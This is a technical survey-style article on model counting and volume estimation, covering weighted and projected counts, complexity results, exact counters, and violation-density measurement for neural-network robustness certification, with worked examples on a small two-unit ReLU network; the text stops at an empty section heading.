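# Model counting and volume estimation for programs and neural networks, with applications to robustness certification

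## What is being counted or measured, and why a yes-or-no answer is not enough

Model counting is the problem of computing how many assignments of values make a logical formula true. Volume estimation is the continuous version of this problem, where the goal is to estimate how much of a space satisfies a given set of constraints. Theorists have worked on counting since the 1970s, and people now use the techniques to check software and, more recently, neural networks. If a program fails on some inputs, these techniques can help measure how large that set of inputs is.

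Ordinary verification determines whether any permitted input breaks a required property, not how large the set of such inputs is. The verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning one input that breaks the property. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes, it either returns a counterexample or proves the property by establishing that none exists. A network that errs on one input in a billion therefore gets the same verdict as one that errs on half of them.

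### Formulas and their models

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬). Most counting programs take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of ORs, while disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs. A model is an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes the formula true, and the model count is the number of models. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) uses the example (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d). Three of the four settings of a and b satisfy the first bracket, and three of the four settings of c and d satisfy the second, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 assignments are models.

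In a weighted count, some models contribute more than others. Each variable has one weight for true and another for false. The weight of a model is the product of the weights of its values, and the weighted count is the sum of these products over all models. Fichte and Hecher give a, b, c and d the weights 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 for true, and 1 minus those weights for false. The weighted count is 0.759, which is the probability that the formula holds when each variable is set independently, with its weights as probabilities.

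A projected count is the number of distinct settings of some chosen variables that can be completed to a model by setting the other variables. For the same formula and the chosen pair a and d, the projected count is 4, because setting b and c to true satisfies the formula whatever the values of a and d. Almost everything to do with networks depends on projected counting, because translating a program or a network into a formula introduces helper variables for the intermediate results, and these must not inflate the count of inputs. *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (2020) uses formulas from network verification that have on the order of 100,000 variables, most of them helpers.

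### A network small enough to measure by hand

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function. The inputs that produce the same pattern form a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

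Suppose the network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) takes inputs between 0 and 1 and fails wherever f is at least 1/2. The first unit is active where x1 + x2 > 1 and the second where x1 > x2. The boundaries of these regions are the two diagonals of the unit square, which cut it into four triangles.

| Triangle | Units that are on | f on the triangle | Where it fails | Failing area |
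|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | neither | 0 | nowhere | 0 |
| Bottom | second | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Top | first | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 3/2 | 1/16 |
| Right | both | 2·x1 − 1 | x1 ≥ 3/4 | 3/16 |

The property fails on three polytopes with a total area of 5/16. Since the square has area 1, the violation density, the share of the input region on which the property fails, is 5/16, or 0.3125. Together, the three polytopes make up the whole strip where x1 is at least 3/4, plus two triangles of area 1/32 each that adjoin its left edge.

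The condition "x lies in the square and f(x) ≥ 1/2" is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) formula, a logical formula whose atoms may be statements of arithmetic, such as linear inequalities. The survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives the general method that the table follows, which is to go through the consistent combinations of true and false atoms that satisfy the formula, compute the volume of each combination's polytope, and add up the volumes. Two units give four combinations to check, but a network with a few hundred units can have astronomically many.

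### Counts, probabilities and areas

We can now cut the square into a 4 × 4 grid and test the network only at the midpoint of each cell. Two bits, p and q, give the column (x1), and two more, r and s, give the row (x2). The network fails at every midpoint of the last column and at the lowest and highest midpoints of the third column. The CNF formula for these failures is p ∧ (q ∨ r ∨ ¬s) ∧ (q ∨ ¬r ∨ s). It has six models, so the network fails at 6/16 of the midpoints, or 0.375.

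That estimate is too high. Four cells fail throughout and two fail in half their area, but the midpoints of those two lie on the edge of the failing region, so both cells are counted in full. A finer grid confines this error to a thinner band of cells along the edge. With 8 cells per side the count is 22 of 64 (0.344), and with 16 per side it is 84 of 256 (0.328). Each doubling of the number of cells per side halves the distance to the true value of 0.3125.

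The same thing happens in any number of dimensions, because only the cells that a boundary cuts can introduce error. Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar (2014), in *Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs*, build on Dyer and Frieze's result that, with enough cells per side, the total volume of the cut cells falls below any chosen tolerance. The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, but the formula does not have to list them, since eight bits per coordinate are enough to index 256 cells per side.

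Chistikov and colleagues also define model count in a way that covers both counts and volumes. They give each variable a measure, which is the number of elements for a discrete variable and length for a continuous one, and define the model count as the measure of the set of models. Their example asks for values of x between 1 and 10 such that some y between 1 and 10 satisfies 2x + y ≤ 6. Over the integers, x can be 1 or 2, so the model count is 2. Over the real numbers, x can be anything from 1 to 2.5, so the model count is 1.5. A volume is therefore only a rough approximation of a count when the grid is coarse, and Zhang and colleagues report counterexamples showing that volumes cannot approximate integer counts to arbitrary precision.

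Binarized networks need no grid, because their weights and activations take only the values +1 and −1, so logic alone can describe the computation. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) translates such networks into CNF and counts the inputs that have the property. If the input has n bits, dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a uniformly random input has the property. When the question concerns a smaller region, the divisor is the number of inputs in that region.

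Real inputs are seldom uniformly distributed, and weights can account for this. Suppose that x1 falls in the upper half of its range only one time in eight. Giving p the weight 1/8 for true and 7/8 for false, and every other bit the weight 1/2, lowers the density on the 4 × 4 grid from 0.375 to 0.094, although the network and the six failing midpoints are unchanged. *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* shows how a program built for unweighted counting can compute such a weighted density by replacing the weights with extra variables. In the example, replacing p by u ∧ v ∧ w, where u, v and w are new bits, gives a formula with 6 models among 64 assignments, and 6/64 is again 0.094.

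Weighted model integration handles mixtures of discrete and continuous variables by summing one integral for each consistent combination of truth values for the atoms. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) illustrates it with a Boolean variable A and two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, where x + y ≤ 1 whenever A is true. If every point has the same weight, the region where A is true has area 1/2 and the region where A is false has area 1, so A has probability 1/3. With the uneven weights used in the paper, the probability is 4/13. Any conditional probability is a ratio of two of these sums.

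### Who needs the number

In formal methods, the oldest reason for wanting more than a yes-or-no answer is reliability. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes an airliner's terrain warning system for which testing has found a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain proximity that makes the alarm sound too late. This counterexample shows that the fault exists, but not how often the fleet meets those conditions, which a certification authority also has to know.

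Engineers may need to know a fault's rate even if they would prefer to repair it. Ray and Thakkar point out that changing a separately qualified component may reopen its certification, and that some misbehaviour stays within tolerated numerical or timing limits and has no local fix. Even a repaired program has a residual failure rate, which somebody may have to certify.

Information leakage gives a different reason, since the yes-or-no answer is often known in advance and therefore useless. Non-interference is the requirement that a program reveal nothing about its secrets through its outputs. A password checker necessarily violates it, because each rejected guess rules out one password. Chu, Hashimoto and Seki (2019), in *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage*, call the requirement too strict in many practical cases, which is why researchers measure how much a program leaks. *Constrained Counting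 and Sampling* (2018) gives the standard measure, in which the most a function can leak, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outputs it can produce. A checker that answers yes or no leaks at most one bit per call, while a function that can return any of 10,000 PINs can leak about 13.3 bits. The number of distinct outputs is a projected count over the output variables. Chu and colleagues also warn that a program can leak little on average over all its runs and still reveal the entire secret in one of them.

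Counting also makes it possible to compare two systems that both fail somewhere. Filieri, Pasareanu and Yang (2015), in *Quantification of Software Changes through Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, compute how the likelihood of an event such as an assertion violation changes from one version of a program to the next, and what percentage of inputs the change affects. For networks, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, argue that a verifier that has found one violation in each of two networks gives no basis for choosing between them. Their toy network, again with two inputs on the unit square, violates its property at 8,951 of 10,201 grid points, or 87.7%. A verifier would report it as unsafe, just as it would a network that fails at a single point. Comparison is perhaps the hardest of these uses to dispute, because it doesn't require deciding how many failures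 are tolerable.

Model counting entered machine learning through probabilistic inference. A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents. Zhang and colleagues explain that encoding the network in logic turns these tables into weights, so the probability of an observation becomes a weighted count. *Model Counting in the Wild* (Shaw and Meel, 2024) collects 2,262 counting problems from 11 application areas, including Bayesian networks, power grids, cryptography and neural networks.

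A yes-or-no answer is not enough for neural networks because they are imperfect. Baluta and colleagues observe that the designers of such systems often claim only that a property holds with high probability, and a single counterexample does not refute that claim. Morettin and colleagues make a sharper point by considering the requirement that no input anywhere change its class under a small perturbation. Any classifier that distinguishes two classes has a boundary between them, and inputs just to one side of it have close neighbours on the other. If even a tiny share of real inputs falls near the boundary, the requirement cannot be satisfied, and the only sensible question left is how large that share is.

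### Robustness in the worst case and under chance

Most verification of networks concerns only the inputs near one fixed input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) states the problem as deciding whether every input in a small neighbourhood of a fixed input has the same label as that input. This neighbourhood is called the perturbation region. For images, it is often the set of all points within a distance r of the original. For binarized networks, Baluta and colleagues use the set of inputs that differ from the original in at most k bits. With 100-bit inputs and k = 3, this set contains 166,751 inputs.

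Worst-case robustness means that no input in the perturbation region changes the network's decision. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution leaves the decision unchanged. Morettin and colleagues associate worst-case robustness with a rational attacker and probabilistic robustness with random noise.

The small network shows how much worst-case and probabilistic robustness can differ. At the input (5/8, 3/8) it outputs 1/4, which is safe. Let each coordinate move by up to r. For any r below 1/8, no reachable input fails, so the network is robust in the worst case. At r = 1/8, only the inputs on the right-hand edge of the perturbation region, where x1 = 3/4, fail. The network is no longer robust in the worst case, but because an edge has no area, a uniformly random perturbation still leaves the decision unchanged with probability 1. Sensor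 noise will practically never produce an input on that edge, while an attacker who knows the network can choose one. At r = 1/4, 9/32 of the region fails, and probabilistic robustness is 23/32, about 0.72.

The gap at r = 1/8 exists only because the inputs are continuous. On a finite set of inputs, one failure makes the count at least 1, so the count is zero exactly when worst-case robustness holds.

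### Two meanings of "close"

Computing exact counts and volumes is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Much of the field therefore works with approximations, and the guarantees they come with matter a great deal.

An additive error bound limits the difference between the reported density and the true one, for example to 0.01. A relative error bound limits their ratio, so the reported value lies between the true value divided by 1 + ε and the true value multiplied by 1 + ε. Randomized methods also allow a probability δ of exceeding the error bound, and an (ε, δ) estimate lies within the factor 1 + ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Shaw and Meel ran their experiments with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For the 84 failing midpoints on the 16 × 16 grid, these settings allow any answer from 47 to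 151, and up to one run in five may fall outside that range.

At a density of 0.3125, the choice between additive and relative error hardly matters, since an additive error of 0.01 amounts to a factor of about 1.03, but it matters a great deal when failures are rare. If the true density is 0.0001, an additive method with tolerance 0.01 can report zero and still be within its tolerance, and the same is true for a system that fails a hundred times as often. A relative estimate must be zero when nothing fails and positive when something does, so it also answers the verifier's yes-or-no question, up to the failure probability δ. It also matters whether the relative error applies to the share of failing inputs or the share of safe ones, because knowing the safe share to within 1% doesn't determine whether one input in a thousand fails or one in a million.

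When failures are rare, random testing needs many more runs to bound the relative error of an estimate than to bound its additive error. Ray and Thakkar put the number of runs needed for a half-width of ε at the order of 1/ε², however rare the failure. For relative error on a density p, Chistikov and colleagues note that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) calculates that, under its assumptions, 4.61 million successful tests support a claimed failure probability of one in a million with 99% confidence. It also suggests that an estimate to within an order of magnitude would be good enough for meaningful decisions about a whole system. This is a very loose requirement on relative error, but an additive guarantee of 0.01 does not meet it when failures are this rare.

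### Five kinds of answer

A method can return a range or a description of a region instead of a single number. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network is safe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes the failing region, so an engineer can see where the bad inputs lie as well as how many there are. It works with the preimage, the set of inputs that a network maps into a given set of outputs, and its guarantees hold with high confidence rather than certainty. The table gives each kind of answer for the network with density 5/16.

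| Kind of answer | Example for the small network | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | The density is 5/16. | Certain |
| Estimate with a proven error | The count on the 16 × 16 grid is within a factor 1.8 of the reported number. | Holds with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Statistical test | The density is below 0.35. | Limited probability of a wrong verdict, chosen in advance |
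| Guaranteed bound | The density is between 4/16 and 6/16. | Certain, though possibly loose |
| Explicit region | Every input with x1 ≥ 3/4 fails; this strip holds four fifths of the failing area. | Certain or high-confidence, depending on the method |

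## Exact counts and exact volumes

An exact count is the most informative answer a counting program can return, but it usually takes the most computation. Complexity theory explains why. In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined #P, the class of counting problems in which a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. He showed that counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a firm has as many jobs as workers and a list of who can do what. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a way to give every worker a different job, if one exists. Counting all the ways is #P-complete, which means the problem is in #P and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

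The same gap appears with formulas. A DNF formula has a model if at least one of its ANDs is free of contradictions, but counting its models is #P-complete. A computer can also quickly decide whether a CNF formula has a model when each clause (an OR) contains only two literals, a literal being a variable or its negation. Fichte and Hecher point out that counting the models of such formulas is still #P-hard.

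Seinosuke Toda later proved that a program that could get exact counts in a single step could answer every question in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. The hierarchy contains questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every" any fixed number of times, such as whether a controller has a setting for which every input leads to a safe output. Hardly any researchers expect all these questions to be solvable in polynomial time, so hardly any expect a polynomial-time exact counter.

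Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard, so it is no easier than exact counting. The unit square shows how a volume can encode a count. The part of the square where x1 + x2 ≤ b has area b²/2 for b between 0 and 1, −b²/2 + 2b − 1 for b between 1 and 2, and 1 for larger b. Twice the coefficient of b² is 1, then −1, then 0. This is a signed count of the corners that the line x1 + x2 = b has passed: (0, 0) adds 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each subtract 1, and (1, 1) adds 1.

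Something similar holds in n dimensions for the condition a1·x1 + … + an·xn ≤ b with positive whole-number weights. As b varies between two neighbouring whole numbers, the volume is a polynomial of degree n in b, so n + 1 exact volumes determine the coefficient of bⁿ. This coefficient, multiplied by n! and by all the weights, equals the number of satisfying corners with an even number of ones minus the number with an odd number. Adding the same large number to every weight separates corners with different numbers of ones, so their contributions no longer cancel. A moderate number of exact volumes then gives the number of corners that satisfy the original condition, and computing that number is #P-complete in general. A single unit of a network compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so computing exact volumes is already #P-hard for a network with one unit.

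Zhang and colleagues add that computing a polytope's exact volume is #P-hard whether the input lists its inequalities or its corners, and that the difficulty is an open question when the input lists both. Randomized algorithms, however, can approximate the volume of a convex body in polynomial time.

### Turning a formula into a network

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting is #P-hard for binarized networks by turning any CNF formula into a network with the same number of solutions. Each variable becomes one input, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause becomes one hidden unit, connected only to the variables in that clause, with weight +1 for a plain variable and −1 for a negated one. If the clause has m literals, the weighted sum is −m when all of them are false and at least −m + 2 otherwise. A threshold between these values makes the unit output +1 exactly when the clause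 is true. The output unit adds the outputs of the n hidden units and returns +1 only if the sum is n.

The formula for the failing midpoints on the 4 × 4 grid, p ∧ (q ∨ r ∨ ¬s) ∧ (q ∨ ¬r ∨ s), gives a network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output unit. The unit for the second clause computes q + r − s, which equals −3 only when q and r are −1 and s is +1, the one combination the clause forbids. The network returns +1 on 6 of its 16 inputs, one for each model of the formula. Since the translation is fast, a fast exact counter for binarized networks would also give a fast exact counter for CNF formulas. The translation needs only one hidden layer, so exact counting is hard even for networks that shallow.

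Because the translation preserves the count, it also limits how well a fast algorithm can estimate it. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no general polynomial-time method can estimate the count to within any chosen relative error unless NP = RP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without giving a false yes and with only a limited probability of missing a true one.

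A relative estimate is positive exactly when the count is, so running such an estimator on the network built from a formula would show, with high probability, whether the formula has a model. A program could rule out a false yes by fixing the variables one at a time, choosing a value for each that keeps the estimate positive, and checking the finished assignment against the formula. This would be a fast algorithm with one-sided error for satisfiability, and therefore for every problem in NP. Few researchers believe such an algorithm exists.

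This conclusion applies to polynomial-time methods for arbitrary networks. It does not rule out additive estimates, relative estimates for special classes such as DNF formulas, or methods that call a satisfiability solver. Such a solver searches for one model and is often fast in practice, though slow in the worst case.

Marzari and colleagues prove the matching result for ordinary networks, that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. Their construction encodes a Boolean formula with three-literal clauses as a ReLU network whose inputs are 0 or 1. If the literals of a clause have values l1, l2 and l3, then 1 − max(0, 1 − l1 − l2 − l3) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A negated variable x enters as 1 − x. The network adds these clause values, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is true, and the safety property treats that output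 as a violation. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to one unsafe input.

This correspondence requires the restriction to 0 and 1. If x and y could both be 1/2, the clause x ∨ y would also produce the value 1, a violation that matches no assignment. Marzari and colleagues suggest relaxing the restriction with a finer grid, but the two counts would then agree only if something else excluded the values between 0 and 1.

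### Branching, splitting and caching

These results concern the worst case. Formulas from real applications often have structure that an exact counter can exploit. Most such counters extend the search that a satisfiability solver uses, and a chain of six clauses shows how:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (c ∨ d) ∧ (d ∨ e) ∧ (e ∨ f) ∧ (f ∨ g)

There are 128 possible assignments. Finding one model is trivial, because setting every variable to true satisfies the formula. To count all the models, the counter first branches on d. If d is true, the clauses (c ∨ d) and (d ∨ e) are satisfied and can be removed. The remaining clauses form two components that share no variables, (a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c) and (e ∨ f) ∧ (f ∨ g). Any model of one can be combined with any model of the other, so the counter can count the models of each component separately and multiply the results.

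For the first component, it branches on c. If c is true, only (a ∨ b) remains, which has 3 models. If c is false, b must be true and a is free, which gives 2 more. The component has 5 models, and the same steps give 5 for the other component. The branch where d is true therefore contributes 5 × 5 = 25 models.

If d is false, c and e must be true, which leaves (a ∨ b) and (f ∨ g). The counter has already counted both and cached the results, so it looks them up and multiplies them to get 3 × 3 = 9. The total is 25 + 9 = 34.

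The choice of the first variable matters because branching on d cut the chain in the middle, whereas branching on a would have left a long chain in one piece. To find good cuts, the counter SharpSAT-TD first computes a tree decomposition, which arranges the variables in overlapping groups connected like a tree. The counter DPMC processes such a tree group by group instead of searching. SUMC2 instead computes how many assignments each clause eliminates and corrects for the overlaps. Fichte and Hecher report that it solved only 7 formulas in one set of 100 from the 2021 competition and 26 in another.

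Projected counting needs one change to the search. When a component contains none of the chosen variables, the counter GPMC only checks whether it is satisfiable, because such a component can only leave the count unchanged or reduce it to zero. A plain counter would also work for the CNF translation of a binarized network. Baluta and colleagues prove that the input bits determine every helper variable, so each input corresponds to at most one model.

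Caches can fill a computer's memory, so the counter Ganak stores a short hash of each component instead of the component itself. Two different components may share a hash, in which case Ganak reuses the wrong count. According to the documentation of *GANAK*, the user chooses δ and the program returns the true count with confidence at least 1 − δ, so its developers call it a "probabilistic exact" counter. When an error does occur, there is no bound on its size. Errors seem to be rare in practice. Sharma (2019) reports in *GANAK* that the program's counts equalled the exact counts on all benchmarks in the experiments.

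### Compiling the formula once

A counter can also record its search as a circuit. In the chain example, the circuit begins with an OR of two cases, d true and d false. Below each case is an AND of separate components, and a cache hit becomes a link to an existing part of the circuit. Such a circuit is in deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF). "Deterministic" means that the inputs of an OR can never be true together, "decomposable" means that the inputs of an AND share no variables, and "negation normal form" means that negation applies only to single variables.

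To count the models of such a circuit, a program replaces each OR with addition, each AND with multiplication and each literal with 1, and multiplies by 2 for every variable that a case leaves free. It visits each connection once, so counting takes time linear in the size of the circuit. Building the circuit is the slow step, since the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula. The programs c2d and D4 both compile formulas into circuits of this kind.

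Compilation is most useful when there are many questions about the same formula. If each variable of the chain is true with probability 1/2, the chain holds with probability 34/128, or about 0.27. If the probability changes to 0.9, replacing each literal's 1 with its probability and each factor of 2 with 1 gives 0.99 for (a ∨ b) and 0.981 for each three-variable component. The complete circuit then gives 0.9 × 0.981² + 0.1 × 0.9² × 0.99², or about 0.946, without any new search. With a compiled network, one could likewise recompute the violation density for many input distributions with little computation, as long as the input bits stay independent.

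A binary decision diagram is a stricter kind of circuit. It reads the variables in a fixed order, with one variable at each node, and merges any two nodes that leave the same formula to be satisfied. If it reads the chain from a to g, it only has to record whether the previous variable was true, so it needs at most two nodes per variable. The number of ways to complete the chain, counted backwards from g, grows as 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34. A less suitable order makes the diagram larger. If it reads a, c, e and g first, it must distinguish seven possibilities for which of b, d and f have to be true.

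### How far current counters get

In the 2023 Model Counting Competition, Fichte and Hecher tested counters on 100 formulas that they had withheld from the developers. They excluded formulas that the original SharpSAT could count within 60 seconds, so the set was harder than a random collection.

| Counter | Main technique | Formulas solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SharpSAT-TD | Search guided by a tree decomposition | 82 |
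| Arjun-GANAK-ApproxMC | Simplification, then exact and approximate counting | 79 |
| D4 | Compilation | 75 |
| ExactMC-Arjun | Simplification, then compilation | 74 |
| Arjun-GANAK | Simplification, then search with a hashed cache | 71 |
| GPMC | Search with special treatment of projection | 64 |
| DPMC | Dynamic programming over a tree | 43 |

The organizers ranked the counters separately for different amounts of permitted error. SharpSAT-TD, an exact counter, came first even in the loosest ranking, which also admitted approximate counters.

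At least one counter solved 90 of the 100 formulas. Five of those had a median of 137,358 variables and about 10^39,088 models, while the ten that no counter solved had a median of only 3,834 variables, so the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The unsolved formulas seemed more entangled. Their median estimated treewidth, which measures how far the connections between variables are from forming a tree, was 172, compared with 67 for most of the solved ones. Fichte and Hecher decline to call this a correlation, because their method finds only upper bounds on the treewidth.

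Progress since then has been gradual. *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (Soos and Meel, 2025) reports that Ganak2, a new version of Ganak, finishes 1,121 of 1,600 formulas from past competitions within an hour, against 1,032 for the previous best counter. Nearly a third of the formulas still take Ganak2 longer than an hour, and like Ganak, it has a small probability of returning a wrong count.

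### Checking a count

A reader can confirm the count of 34 by hand, but not a 16-digit count. The competition got its reference counts by running the previous year's three best counters. Agreement between counters is useful evidence, but it is weaker when they share code. Ganak, for example, builds on parts of SharpSAT and GPMC. Fichte and Hecher distinguish exact counters that use arbitrary-precision arithmetic from those that may lose a little precision on large numbers.

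A proof-producing counter provides stronger evidence because it outputs, along with the count, a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The core of this certificate can be a d-DNNF circuit. The checker first confirms that the inputs of each AND share no variables and that no two inputs of an OR can be true at once. The second condition is easy to check when every OR is a branch on one variable.

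The checker must then confirm that the circuit and the formula have the same models. Confirming that every model of the circuit satisfies the formula is the fast half. For each clause, the checker sets all the clause's literals to false in the circuit and counts again. A count of zero means that no model of the circuit violates the clause. In the chain example, setting a and b to false makes every case of the circuit zero, so the circuit passes the check for that clause.

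The counter must also show that the circuit has not missed any models. This can be as hard as proving that a formula has no models at all, so the counter has to supply a logical proof that the checker can follow step by step. The checker then recomputes the count by addition and multiplication. The user has to trust the checker and the translation of the network into a formula, but no longer has to trust the counter. The proof takes extra time and storage, since it may be about as long as the search itself.

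### Decision diagrams for binarized networks

Binarized networks suit decision diagrams because each unit's output depends only on how many of its inputs match its weights. A diagram for one unit can read the inputs in order and keep a running count of the matches. After i inputs, the count has at most i + 1 possible values, so a unit with 100 inputs needs at most 5,050 nodes, even though those inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Counting is therefore easy for such a unit, whereas the volume problem for one unit with arbitrary whole-number weights is #P-hard.

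The main danger for this approach is diagram width, which becomes a problem when several units share the same inputs. A diagram for the next layer may have to track the running totals of all these units at once. With ten units, there are up to 91¹⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, combinations of totals after 90 inputs. The diagram merges combinations that lead to the same final decision. Many may do so, but there is no guarantee that enough will merge to keep the diagram narrow.

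Restricting the inputs to a small perturbation region makes counting easier. The diagram only has to keep an additional count of flipped bits, and every path that exceeds the limit can be dropped. For very small regions, no diagram is needed. Only 166,751 inputs differ from a 100-bit original in at most three bits, which is few enough to run through the network one by one. With up to ten flipped bits, there are about 19 trillion inputs, so some way of sharing work between them is essential.

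BDD4BNN, a 2021 framework cited by Marzari and colleagues, uses binary decision diagrams to analyze binarized networks quantitatively. Baluta and colleagues instead estimate the count by random hashing on a CNF formula, which grows linearly with the network, whereas a diagram can grow exponentially. If the diagram fits in memory, it gives an exact count and can be reused for further queries with little extra computation, while hashing needs a new estimate for each query. Hashing therefore looks like the safer choice for wide networks, and diagrams the better one for narrow networks or small regions.

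Neither approach extends directly to ordinary networks. Marzari and colleagues warn that binarizing a network generally changes which inputs violate a property, so an exact count for the binarized version may be a poor guide to the original.

### Adding up polytopes

For continuous inputs, the volume of an SMT formula is a sum of polytope volumes, as in the table for the small network. Zhang and colleagues describe how a solver finds the combinations of true and false inequalities that make the formula true and discards those that no real numbers can satisfy. Any two of the remaining combinations differ on at least one inequality, so their polytopes can overlap only at their boundaries, and the sum counts no volume twice.

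For the small network with density 5/16, the formula contains five inequalities besides the limits of the square. Two determine which units are on, and the other three determine where the output reaches 1/2 in the bottom, top and right triangles. Fixing the truth values of all five splits the failing region into seven pieces, three of area 1/16 and four of area 1/32. Some of these splits are unnecessary, because whether a point in the right triangle fails depends only on the inequality x1 ≥ 3/4, not on the inequalities for the other two triangles. The bunch strategy of Zhang and colleagues removes such splits by flipping one inequality at a time and merging neighbouring combinations that also satisfy the formula. This reduces the seven pieces to the three polytopes of area 1/16, 1/16 and 3/16, which saves four volume computations.

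In high dimensions, even one polytope can be too hard to measure or count exactly. Lasserre's method, which needs only the inequalities that define the polytope, breaks it into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, and adds and subtracts their volumes. Zhang and colleagues report that it handles around 10 dimensions very efficiently but may run out of memory with only slightly more. For whole-number inputs, the program LattE counts the grid points in a polytope. It reaches about 16 dimensions, but only 7 on hard random examples. Both methods fall far short of the 784 dimensions of a 28 × 28 greyscale image.

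### Integrating a density

Weighted model integration replaces each of these volumes with the integral of a weight function. The earlier example from Morettin and colleagues, in which A requires x + y ≤ 1, has three pieces under the uneven weights:

| Piece | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| A true, x + y ≤ 1 | x | 1/6 |
| A false, x + y ≤ 1 | x·y | 1/24 |
| A false, x + y > 1 | y | 1/3 |

The integrals add up to 13/24, and dividing the first by this total gives the probability of 4/13 for A.

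Morettin and colleagues use this to verify machine learning systems. The user supplies a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a threshold k. The task is to decide whether the output condition holds with probability at least k when the input condition holds. This conditional probability can be computed from two weighted integrals. Setting k to 1 gives the deterministic requirement, except that it allows failures of probability zero.

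As on the 4 × 4 grid, the answer depends on the input distribution. If the inputs to the small network follow the density 2(1 − x1), which gives more weight to small values of x1, the failing strip where x1 ≥ 3/4 has probability 1/16 and the two adjoining triangles together have probability 1/24. The total is 5/48, or about 0.104, which is exactly one third of the violation density under uniform inputs.

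The main advantage of this approach is that it applies to many kinds of models and properties. A ReLU unit is an if-then-else statement with linear conditions, and so is each decision in a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. One formula can therefore contain both a network and a forest, and the integral can give the probability that they disagree. Morettin and colleagues also verify robustness to noise, monotonicity (whether raising an input can only move the output in one direction) and group fairness. A fairness requirement might compare how often a network approves applicants from two groups. This requires a distribution over the applicants, which can itself be a model learned from data.

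An exact integral is only as accurate as this distribution. Most exact solvers work with piecewise polynomials, which can approximate any density closely but cannot reproduce a Gaussian exactly, so for a Gaussian they give the exact answer for a slightly different distribution. Morettin and colleagues also allow solvers that integrate by random sampling, which can use Gaussians directly but return estimates.

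Morettin and colleagues' approach is broad, but they say it must overcome several obstacles before it can handle large systems. Their prototype reduces the work in two ways. It computes the range of values that each part of a system can take and removes impossible branches, and it splits the input space into separate problems. As an example of the first technique, take the small network around the input (5/8, 3/8). If each coordinate moves by at most 1/16, x1 − x2 stays between 1/8 and 3/8, so the second unit is always on and there are two combinations to examine instead of four. They report that the two techniques significantly reduce running time on networks and random forests, though neither removes the exponential worst case.

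### The size at which exact methods stop

Marzari and colleagues measure the limit most clearly for ordinary ReLU networks. Their exact counter repeatedly halves the input region until a verifier confirms that each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. They ran it on randomly generated networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each. With two inputs, it took 234, 196 and 210 minutes to compute violation densities of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours on any of the three networks, and it also failed on a network with ten inputs.

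The method reached the same time limit on every network tested from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system used as a standard verification benchmark. These networks are tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, with only five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The method's practical limit therefore lies between two and five inputs at 64 hidden units.

A faster verifier would raise this limit. The experiments ran on a desktop computer with a verifier from 2018, and the counter can use any newer one that always returns a correct verdict. But the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. A single layer of 64 ReLU units can divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 2,081 regions. With five inputs the maximum is about 8.3 million, and with ten it is about 184 billion. A counter doesn't always have to visit every region, because groups of regions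 may be safe or unsafe together. If it did have to visit them all, a thousandfold increase in computing speed would not be enough to get from two inputs to five.

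## Counting the inputs on which a program fails

Failing inputs are often easier to count for ordinary programs than for neural networks, because a single run of a program makes few decisions and most of these depend on only one or two input variables. Probabilistic symbolic execution takes advantage of this by grouping inputs that follow the same path through the code, counting the inputs in each group, and adding up the counts for the groups that end in a failure.

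### From paths to a failure probability

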